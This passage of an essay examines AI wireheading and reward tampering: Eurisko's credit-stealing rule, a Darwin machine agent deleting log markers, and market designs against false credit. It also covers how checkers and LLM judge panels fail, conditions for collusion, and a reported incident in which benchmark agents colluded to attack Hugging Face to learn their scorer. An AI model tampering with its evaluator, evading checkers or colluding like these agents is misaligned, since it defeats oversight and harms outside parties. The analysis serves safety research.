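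Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other change if it must always reach a decision. The proof is a diagonal argument, and they acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because a program could work through every sequence of flips and turn that gate into a perfect one. A gate can still avoid every bad change if it is allowed to reject some good ones.

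Their result about limited tests matters more in practice. If a gate runs each of finitely many candidates for a fixed time, it can reliably find one with a better test score. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. For instance, a machine tested on its first 100 moves could keep improving those moves while making its later ones worse.

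Tampering is the extreme case. The Darwin machine's agent that deleted its log markers got a perfect score while still faking tool calls. A statistical gate would have approved that edit, and more test tasks would only have strengthened the statistical case for it. Wu and colleagues therefore require a *protected verification layer* that no proposed change may rewrite or bypass. This layer includes the evaluator, access to the test data and the record of the error budget. In the Darwin machine, it would have had to include both the scoring function and the code that wrote the markers.

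Proof may be most useful for this layer. Programmers can keep the layer small and write it so that it is easy to verify, and since it doesn't choose its own replacement, it never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The machine can improve everything else by testing. A change to the evaluator needs a separate justification, as Wu and colleagues say, and that justification can't come from the evaluator's own score.

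## Does competition between agents weed out wireheads?

Competition might provide a test of agents that doesn't rely on any agent's own evaluator. An agent that only inflates its reward does no useful work, so rivals that do the work should take its customers, computing time or food, and wireheads should die out. This holds only if wireheading deprives an agent of what it needs to survive and multiply, which isn't always true.

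Competition has a mixed record of weeding out wireheads among people. Besides addicts, Tyler counts bank robbers and counterfeiters as wireheads, because society uses money to motivate productive work and they get the money without the work. Forgers do the same with qualifications, reputations and citizenship, and some companies use false accounts to raise their share price. Tyler credits policing with keeping wireheads in the minority. He gives no figures to show this, but he is probably right, because competition alone does little against a good forgery. A forged banknote buys as much as a real one until somebody spots it, and a company that invents its profits can draw investors away from an honest rival. Addiction is different because it often damages the addict's health and work even if nobody is checking.

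Tomasik (2014), in an essay on wireheading in animals and machines, makes the evolutionary version of the argument. An animal that cares more about its next dose of a drug than about food or sex leaves fewer offspring. If the drug is common enough, selection will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. Tomasik adds that most animals don't know how to fake their own rewards. An animal running from a predator can't decide to believe it is safe, because it has no conscious control over the neural connections that store its beliefs.

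Tomasik calls the argument speculative and mentions having heard of real AIs that wireheaded. The argument also requires time, because selection can act against a drug that has been around for many generations but not against one that appeared last year. He notes that people still like junk food and video games, which satisfy human desires without helping anyone survive.

### Two populations

Suppose half of a population are wireheads and the offspring of each kind are the same kind as their parents. If a wirehead leaves *r* offspring for every one that an honest agent leaves, the wireheads' share after *n* generations is

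*r*ⁿ / (1 + *r*ⁿ).

In one population, agents reproduce according to the work they actually do, and wireheads have 10% fewer offspring than honest agents, so *r* = 0.9. In the other, somebody copies agents in proportion to their reported scores. Wireheads report 1.0 and honest agents report 0.8, so *r* = 1.0/0.8 = 1.25.

| Generation | Wireheads when selection depends on work | Wireheads when selection depends on reported score |
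|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 11% | 99% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive resembles the second population, since it favours parents with high reported scores.

Even in the first population, wireheads won't disappear if new ones keep arising. If 1% of honest agents' offspring are wireheads, their share settles at 10%. In the second population, competition alone favors wireheads, but auditing can reverse this. Suppose somebody audits a fraction *c* of the reports and gives a score of zero to any wirehead they catch. Wireheads then average 1 − *c*, which is less than the honest agents' 0.8 once *c* exceeds 20%.

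### The rule that claimed credit

Eurisko, the program that once met its own revised standards by doing nothing all night, was a population of rules. Some were about a subject such as number theory, and others were about how to make and judge rules. Each rule had a number called its Worth, up to about 1,000, and rules with higher Worth got more of the computer's time.

Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first rules the program invented, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. They eventually found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was input tampering, because H59 falsified the record that determined its Worth. Competition made things worse, because H59 gained influence as a result.

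Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. During one project he also went through the results himself every morning, removing rules he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked.

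In that project, Eurisko designed fleets of spaceships for the war game Traveller, and Worth depended on how the designs did in simulated battles. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried them kept losing. Eurisko's fleets then won the national tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982.

Selecting designs by their results still favoured loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough people to run the ship. Lenat was happy because he wanted to win the game, but someone designing real warships would have called it reward hacking.

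### Money that agents can't create

Miller and Drexler (1988) argue in *Comparative Ecology* that H59 succeeded because Eurisko's rules could assert value. A rule's Worth gave it a claim on computing time, and rules could create Worth out of nothing. They call the result a parasite, a program that uses resources and returns nothing useful.

Forbidding rules from rewarding themselves wouldn't be enough, they argue, because groups of rules would come to reward one another. A rule might also give "kickbacks" to a judge that already rated it highly. This would help the rule even if the judge's rating stayed the same, because the judge would gain influence. Lenat's protected code could prevent this only if it included every rule that assigns value. Much of Eurisko would then be unable to improve, though self-improvement was the program's purpose.

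Miller and Drexler propose a currency that agents can pass on but never create. A rule would have to pay for computing time and for the services of other rules. Suppose two useless rules start with a total of 100 units, pay each other 10 units every round, and each pay 1 unit for computing time. Their payments to each other cancel out, so they will run out of money after 50 rounds. The same limit applies to a conspiracy of any size, because a group can only gain money from somebody outside it. In Eurisko, the two rules could have kept raising each other's Worth up to the maximum.

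The currency requires enforced property rights. *Encapsulation*, which stops one program from reaching into another's private data, would prevent theft, and cryptography would prevent forgery. New money would come from outside funders, ultimately human users, who pay only for end results. Rules inside the market could then freely invest in and judge one another, since they would lose their own money if they judged badly.

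Miller and Drexler admit that the proposal doesn't stop a seller from defrauding a buyer by persuading it to pay for something worthless. They expect wary buyers to drive such sellers out, and compare this to a tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had programs play the *prisoner's dilemma* repeatedly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

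A "con man" who always defects earns 1,000 points over 200 rounds against a "sucker" who always cooperates. Against TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, the con man earns only 204. TIT FOR TAT earns 600 against a sucker or another copy of itself. While con men are rare, they therefore do better than TIT FOR TAT if suckers outnumber it, but fall behind once suckers become the minority. In the simulated populations that Miller and Drexler describe, con men flourished by exploiting suckers until suckers ran short, then lost to TIT FOR TAT.

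But a player using TIT FOR TAT always knows when its opponent has defected, whereas a buyer may have to pay to find out whether a product is any good, and may never deal with the same seller again. Miller and Drexler suggest trademarks and reputation agencies, which let buyers learn from one another's experience. Miller and Drexler present many of their points as hypotheses to test.

### The Hayek machine

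John Holland had already used an economic model in his *classifier systems*, populations of simple rules that pass credit to one another for helping to earn a reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argue that these systems left it unclear who owned the reward. Many rules acted at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could gain reward by being active at the right moment even if it made the system worse. Suppose three useful rules share a reward of 12 and get 4 each. If a fourth rule joins in and its interference reduces the reward to 8, the fourth rule still gets 2. Baum and Durdanovic were promoting a rival design, but this is a real flaw in any scheme that rewards agents for being active.

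They called their own system Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It is a population of small programs, each with its own money, that take turns working on a puzzle. They follow Miller and Drexler in requiring that everything has an owner, that all trades are voluntary, and that whatever one agent pays another receives. An auction decides who acts next:

1. Each agent simulates its moves and estimates how much the resulting position would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
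2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and makes its moves.
3. It keeps any reward that the puzzle then pays, and it receives the winning bid from the next auction.

Suppose solving a puzzle pays 100. One agent buys control for 20, makes some moves and sells control for 50 to a second agent, which makes more moves and sells it for 80 to a third, which finishes the puzzle and collects the 100. Their profits are 30, 30 and 20, so the first two get paid for useful work that earned no immediate reward. Agents don't profit from exaggerating what a position is worth, because they bid their own money. If a useless agent bids 90 for the position that the third agent values at 80, and then resells it for 80, it loses 10.

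Agents that fall below their starting capital disappear, and any agent with more than ten times that amount produces a mutated copy of itself. The owner of a position can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes an earlier version in which new agents could enter the market only if they had a higher expected value than their direct competitors.

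The main test was Blocks World, where Hayek has to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks. It gets a reward only if it declares the job finished and the copy is correct. The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. In that run, Hayek had a function, supplied by Baum and Durdanovic, that counts the correct blocks. Without the function, it evolved a rough substitute and solved stacks of about 50. The other learning methods they tried solved stacks of eight blocks at most, even with the function. Hayek also solved 15 puzzles from the commercial game Rush Hour and learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, but then stopped improving.

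In other runs, Baum and Durdanovic broke the economic rules on purpose. When they left agents any way to create money, the population learned to exploit it and didn't solve the hard problems. Somers (2010), in *Compuchemical Economies*, quotes a warning from Baum's book *What Is Thought?* that an evolutionary program "will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply". To test property rights, Baum and Durdanovic chose auction winners at random, with higher bidders more likely to win, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping its position. The agents in these runs never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. This test is less clear, because random choice also lets bad moves into a long sequence, and those moves could ruin the sequence even if every agent respected property.

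The experiments support Miller and Drexler's central claim that conserved money and enforced property can stop agents from profiting by false credit. But the agents could not tamper with the puzzle's payment. They could only look at blocks, pick them up, put them down and declare the job finished. If one of them had managed to get paid for an unfinished stack, the auctions would have passed the money back to every agent that helped set up the fraud. The market rewards whatever brings in money from outside, so the outside payment still has to be hard to get by cheating.

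### Creatures that inherit their rewards

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited its own reward function, a small neural network that rated its situation, and learned during its life to repeat actions that this network rated well. Nobody scored or rewarded the creatures from outside. Those that survived and gathered enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited the reward function with occasional changes.

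A creature can be born a wirehead in such a world, with a reward function that gives everything the maximum reward. It would have no reason to learn to find food and would starve unless its inborn habits kept it fed. This is the first population in the table, where a false reward doesn't help anyone reproduce. But this kind of selection favours creatures that survive, whatever they value. Breeding AIs this way would produce agents that are good at staying in operation, which could include a wirehead that defends its reward from people trying to switch it off.

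### Users, benchmarks and revenue

Developers and customers also select AI agents by keeping some and dropping others. How well this weeds out wireheads is partly guesswork, because the evidence above comes from puzzles, games and animals. An agent that visibly does nothing will lose its customers quickly, but a wirehead that appears to work is harder to weed out.

Agents selected by benchmark resemble the second population whenever they can tamper with the test. An agent that raises its score by tampering beats an honest one of equal ability. Developers who copy the winner then spread the tampering, and more competition speeds this up.

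Users can do better because they see some of the results. Someone whose new program crashes will try another agent, but someone who asks for a summary of a long report may never find out that half the summary was invented. With the scores used earlier, wireheads lose only if somebody catches more than 20% of their false reports. If users catch 5%, wireheads still win, averaging 0.95 against 0.8 for honest agents. Reputation helps, as Miller and Drexler hoped, because a user who catches a false report can warn the others, provided that the agents can't forge the reviews.

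Revenue is a better measure than a score that agents award themselves, because an agent can't ordinarily create its customers' money. Using revenue would have stopped H59. But customers pay for what they believe they are getting, so a convincing fraud can earn revenue for as long as it lasts. Property is also less safe than it was in Hayek, where agents had no instruction for stealing. If an agent can run programs on an ordinary computer or has access to a bank account, only the computer's security keeps it from stealing, unless it has some reason of its own not to.

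Competition also can't weed out wireheads if they have no honest rivals. If most agents on the market use the same underlying model, they may share a tendency to tamper, and customers will have nobody better to switch to. A wirehead that usually does its job well will survive for a long time even against honest rivals. If tampering reduces its offspring by 1% per generation instead of 10%, the wireheads' share falls only from 50% to 45% over 20 generations.

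Selection also acts only after an agent has failed. This is tolerable when the failure is a bad summary, but a very capable agent that had taken control of its own reward and the computers it runs on could keep running after losing all its customers.

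## Can agents that check one another prevent tampering?

Unlike selection, checking can stop an agent while it is still working. In the simplest design, one agent does the task and a separate checker grades it. This prevents the agent from writing its own grade, as Africa and Ting's models did, but the agent can still mislead or interfere with the checker. Designers have proposed combining several checkers, having some search for faults, and spreading the work over many specialised agents so that there is no single reward to seize. These designs work only if the checkers make different mistakes and don't collude with the agents they check.

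### How much checking is enough?

In the earlier example, with a discount of 0.9 and an honest reward of 0.8, undetected tampering was worth 10 and honesty 8, but a 3% chance per step of a permanent shutdown made honesty the better choice. If checkers catch the agent with probability *d* at each step, tampering is worth

1 + 0.9(1 − *d*) + [0.9(1 − *d*)]² + … = 1/[1 − 0.9(1 − *d*)],

which falls below 8 once *d* exceeds about 2.8%.

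| Checkers, each catching 1% per step | Chance that at least one notices | Value of tampering (honesty: 8) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 9.2 |
| Two, independent | 2% | 8.5 |
| Three, independent | 3% | 7.9 |
| Three with the same blind spot | 1% | 9.2 |

Three independent checkers are enough to deter this agent. Three that notice and miss exactly the same things are worth no more than one.

The detection rate needed to deter tampering depends heavily on the reward for honest work. For an honest reward *r* and discount γ, tampering is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection per step, *d*, exceeds (1 − γ)(1 − *r*)/(γ*r*). With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, the threshold is about 11%. If *r* falls to 0.1, even certain detection only makes the two options equal, because a single step of tampering yields as much reward as a lifetime of honest work. Patient agents are easier to deter because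 they give more weight to the future rewards they would lose. With *r* at 0.8, the threshold is about 0.25% for γ = 0.99 and 25% for γ = 0.5. A later punishment can't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, so MONA's short-sighted agents need a checker that acts before the reward arrives.

Punishing tampering matters as much as detecting it. If people catch an agent tampering and return it to honest work without a penalty, the agent loses nothing by trying, so tampering is still worthwhile for it no matter how often they catch it.

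### Many judges, few opinions

Developers already use panels of language models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who had already answered the same question.

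If the average correlation between the judges' errors is φ, then *k* judges provide about as much information as

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent ones. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would have been expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, close to the best single model's 71.8% and well below the 94% or so that would have been expected from independent judges of the same quality. On a second dataset the panel scored 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. Established ways of weighting the votes recovered at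 most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors, since a model that sides with a minority of people on an ambiguous question could have good reasons. But Kohli's comparison partly accounted for how much people disagreed, and the nine judges were again equivalent to about two independent judges on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses. Kohli also cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models, which on some benchmarks agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

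Better models' errors don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

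Mixing strong and weak judges helped more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because independent judges add little if they are often wrong. The three leading models from different companies scored 93.3% by themselves.

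Shared errors can also distort the statistical tests that a self-improving system might use to approve its changes. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system was significantly better under a test that counted every vote as separate evidence, but not under a test that accounted for repeated votes on the same example. A gate like TRUST would give false assurance if its designers treated panel votes as independent.

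These studies measured mistakes on ordinary questions, and none asked the judges to catch an agent tampering. The effective number of judges also isn't a probability of detection, so it can't simply replace the number of checkers in the table above. Deliberate tampering is probably harder to catch than the averages suggest, because an agent can look for cases that fool every judge. About 5% of Kohli's questions fooled all nine judges. An agent that could choose from 20 questions like Kohli's would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that fooled them all. The REALab agent found this kind of gap in its detector when it learned to move its blocks a little at a time.

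### A checker that only has to be right once

On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

An evaluator that searches for faults can avoid this problem if it can demonstrate what it finds. A critic that read the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits could have pointed to the deleted code that wrote the log markers. One person could then have confirmed the deletion, whatever the other critics thought. Checking such a fault takes very little skill, even though finding it may take a lot. This works less well when the fault is a matter of judgement, such as an overly optimistic forecast.

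The rule for combining verdicts therefore matters. If the three independent checkers each have a 1% chance of noticing, but two must agree to stop an agent, the chance of stopping it falls to about 0.03% per step. That is far below the 1% for a single checker that can act alone, and tampering is again worth almost 10.

Letting any one checker stop the agent gives the 3% in the table, but it also adds up their false alarms. If each checker wrongly shuts down an honest agent once in 1,000 steps, honesty is worth only about 7.8, and tampering, at 7.9, is again the better option. So a critic should probably be able to trigger an investigation but not a punishment. People would also have to verify the critic's reports, since a critic rewarded for reporting faults has a reason to invent them.

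In the thermometer example, the critics would also need another source of information, such as measurements of sea ice.

### A society with no single reward

Separate evaluators are part of a larger proposal by Eric Drexler, who had earlier designed markets for software agents with Mark Miller. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI could consist of many systems that perform particular tasks, rather than one agent pursuing one goal. He calls this *Comprehensive AI Services*. Developing new systems is one of the tasks, so the technology as a whole can improve quickly without any agent rewriting itself.

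His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how such systems could handle a large project. Competing models propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out small steps within a budget and schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. In the climate example, the agent that runs the cooling equipment would have no influence over the temperature measurements, and the system that takes them would get no credit for a low reading.

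Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, apply similar reasoning to the whole world. They regard civilisation, made up of people, institutions and machines, as already a superintelligence, and think it is safe largely because it has no utility function. It serves many ends through negotiation, so there is no single counter for anyone to overwrite. They argue that anyone able to control what the first very capable machine does should use that control to distribute many such machines among different owners, with checks and balances between them. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers, they say, were trying more to avoid tyranny than to design an ideal government.

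Dividing up the work limits what an agent gains by seizing one reward, but each part may still have a reward of its own. A translation service could fool its evaluator even if it had no influence on anything else. Dividing a single machine into modules can even create a new way to wirehead. Suppose one module scores plans by how good they would be for the world, and another picks the plan with the highest score. If the second module becomes very capable and aims at high scores over the long run, it has a reason to pick plans that corrupt the first. The machine would then wirehead even though its utility function refers to the world. Designers could avoid this by training the second module only on the quality of its present choice, much as MONA does. Drexler says that his model mitigates the problems of controlling general AI agents but doesn't solve them.

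In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues think that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have different skills and are not generally intelligent alone. They propose four layers of defence: the rules of the market where the agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Their market would keep a tamper-proof record of what agents do, tie every agent to a legal owner, and slow or halt trading when activity looked dangerous.

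One of their proposals adds the penalty that deterrence needs by requiring an agent to deposit a stake before it takes on a high-stakes task. The agent forfeits the stake if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose the agent in the example loses its stake on the step after it is caught and then returns to honest work. A checker that catches 1% of tampering per step makes tampering unprofitable if the stake exceeds about 22 units of reward, which is what the agent would earn from about 28 steps of honest work. With three independent checkers, a stake of about 7.5 is enough. This works only if the agent values the stake, and a wirehead that can write its own reward may not.

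An overseer also gives agents a new target to deceive. In the proposed market, AI judges decide whether complicated work meets the terms of a contract, and their verdict releases the payment, so an agent that can fool the judge gets paid without doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. They say their four layers would be robust enough if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated, but judge panels don't meet that assumption. If each layer misses one attack in ten, four independent layers together miss only one in 10,000, while four layers with the same weakness still miss one in ten.

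Decentralised designs also depend on ordinary computer security, since a checker is useless once the agent being checked controls the checker's computer. Peterson and colleagues treat security as a precondition for their proposal. They point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, so it could protect the evaluators from machines much cleverer than their designers. But it assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, and it can't protect against faults in programs that run on top of seL4. In one of their examples, thieves took $60 million from an investment fund run by software on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Ethereum worked correctly, but the fund's own code had a bug. Peterson and colleagues also doubt that companies will pay for better foundations, since they think a security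 mechanism that reduces performance by even 3% is unlikely to spread widely.

### When would the checkers collude?

Checkers can also fail on purpose. *Collusion* means cooperation between agents against the purpose for which people set them to compete with or check one another. A common objection to using untrusted machines as checks is that sufficiently intelligent ones would collude against people. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile, and that designers can choose conditions that disrupt it:

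| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plan survives | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims |
| Communication | Between any pair | Through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visibility |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Missing |

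He thinks ordinary engineering already favours most of the disruptive conditions. Designers want different systems to propose answers and criticise them, they limit connections between components to keep a system manageable, and they often apply a fixed model to one problem at a time. If any one of several critics can expose a deception, the deceivers have to win over all of them.

This is a good argument about question-answering systems that run briefly and remember nothing, but it is weaker for the networks of agents that people are now building. Tomašev and colleagues cite Hammond and colleagues' (2025) warning that interacting agents may collude or fail to coordinate, yet their network is useful because its agents communicate freely. They also want agents to have lasting identities and reputations, which means repeated dealings and visible behaviour. These conditions let TIT FOR TAT punish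 a cheat, but they also let agents reward one another for keeping quiet. Pricing programs have learned to hold prices above the competitive level just by watching the market, without exchanging messages.

The evidence on judges also gives reason to doubt that critics are diverse just because they come from different companies. Two such models may still share many blind spots, so both could miss the same deception without colluding.

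### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers reached some of its private records.

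The agents mainly wanted to learn how their scorer worked. Many had tasks that an unintended flaw in the benchmark made impossible to complete in the required way, so they looked for a way to pass anyway. They hoped to find useful information on Hugging Face. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to this classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. It also doesn't know whether the agents would have managed to cheat, because many stopped unexpectedly before they could submit their work.

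The deterrence formula may explain why the threat of failure deterred the agents so little. On an impossible task the honest reward is zero, so an agent loses nothing if someone catches it and ends its run. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own chance of success but would help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

Believing in a second check didn't make the agents honest either. They believed that the scorer would examine how they had obtained an answer as well as the answer, so they spent days trying to defeat this check. METR understands that OpenAI had not put it in place. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of oversight from agents, and the Darwin machine's agents did cheat more often when they could see the scoring function. But hiding these details also gives agents a motive to break in and find them, so they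 need strong security.

Most of Drexler's conditions for collusion were present. The agents could communicate freely and watch one another's progress over several days. They were also very similar. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model. The large number of agents, which Drexler expects to make collusion harder, gave no visible protection, since the attack could proceed without the agents that stayed out. METR also saw no free-riding, and agents often shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks. This behavior is a problem for any safeguard that relies on self-interest to break up collusion.

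Nobody had told these agents to check one another, so the incident doesn't directly test Drexler's design, but it does show how little checking they did unprompted. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A designer could fix both problems by giving some agents the job of reporting misconduct and a channel for doing so.

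Objections from other agents occasionally had an effect. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. But many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, sometimes because their peers were doing it.

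The investigators faced the same difficulty with independent checking. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to search it. Greenblatt estimates that this model had produced about 5% of the activity under investigation. METR acknowledges that it would have had trouble telling whether the model's analysis was deceptive. A model from another company might have been safer, though Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that it could have missed many of the same things.

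## Do several agents together escape the limits on self-knowledge?

The theorems of Gödel, Löb and Turing apply to a group of agents as well as to a single agent, because a finite number of programs that exchange messages amount to one larger program. A programmer could write it as a loop that runs each agent for one step, delivers any messages and starts again. If the group could correctly predict whether any program will print "yes", this single program could too, and the diagonal argument rules that out. The same is true if the group creates new agents, since the loop can include them as they appear. An agent that can't fully predict itself or prove itself reliable might still do better if a second agent studied it from outside, and a third could study the second, but the group as a whole would remain subject to the theorems.

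Agents can't get round Gödel by vouching for each other, either. Suppose one agent reasons in a formal system *A* and another in a system *B*, both of which include basic arithmetic, and each system proves that the other is consistent. Then *A* can reason as follows:

1. If *A* is inconsistent, a finite calculation shows it, and *B* can verify that calculation.
2. But *B* also proves that *A* is consistent, so in that case *B* contradicts itself.
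3. *B* is consistent, so *A* must be consistent too.

*A* has now proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Longer circles fail for the same reason.

### Heads or tails

One agent can still know things about another that the other can't know about itself. A machine with 10 bits of memory can store the complete state of a 4-bit machine and have 6 bits left. A fast agent can run a slow agent's program and see the result before the slow agent does. This works for a chain in which each agent models a simpler one, but no agent models the one at the top.

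It doesn't work in general for a circle of agents. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows this with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The Matcher wins if the choices are the same, and otherwise the Mismatcher wins. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code.

If each player could predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent. If the Matcher were going to choose heads, the Mismatcher would foresee this and choose tails, but the Matcher would foresee that and choose tails too, contradicting its choice of heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If the players instead try to predict each other by running each other's code, the Matcher has to simulate a Mismatcher that is simulating the Matcher, and neither ever chooses. Fallenstein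 and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who pointed out that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

### Predicting the odds

Game theorists usually solve Matching Pennies by having both players choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues derive this solution from prediction, using an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query the oracle about whether another program *M*, which may query the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

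A program can query the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one-half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*, because it outputs 1 only after a "no". If 1 − *q* were above one-half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, but then 1 − *q* would be 0. If 1 − *q* were below one-half, the oracle would always answer "no", and 1 − *q* would be 1. The only consistent value is *q* = 1/2, so the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin.

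In Matching Pennies, the Matcher asks whether the Mismatcher's chance of heads is above 50% and chooses heads if the answer is "yes". The Mismatcher asks the same about the Matcher and chooses tails if so. The answers are consistent only if both chances are exactly 50%. Each player then knows the other's exact odds, but this doesn't help it guess the other's next choice. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

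No program can replace the oracle. Suppose one could calculate *q* to within 1/3. A second program could then use it to estimate the oracle's answer about that second program, and output 0 if the estimate of *q* is above one-half and 1 otherwise. The second program is deterministic, so *q* must be exactly 0 or 1. The estimate is accurate enough to tell which, so the program outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. It also proves that at least one such oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they approach the oracle's, but nobody can tell how close they are at any point.

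The players must also share the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes as critical and hard to justify. If two players both want to make the same choice, one oracle could lead them both to choose heads and another could lead them both to choose tails, so players with different oracles might fail to match.

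### Checking what one cannot solve

A group that improves itself often needs a weaker agent to judge a stronger one, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call *Vingean reflection*. The weaker agent's main advantage is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a completed Sudoku. Computer scientists make this precise by sorting problems into classes, using limits on computing resources. A *polynomial* limit grows like a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*², and an *exponential* one grows like 2ⁿ. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

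| Class | Problems it contains | Help that a polynomial-time checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can solve them in polynomial time | None |
| NP | Every "yes" answer has a short, easily checked proof | A written proof |
| PSPACE | A program can solve them with polynomial memory, however long it takes | One untrusted prover to question |
| NEXP | Every "yes" answer has a proof, which may be exponentially long | Two untrusted provers that can't communicate |

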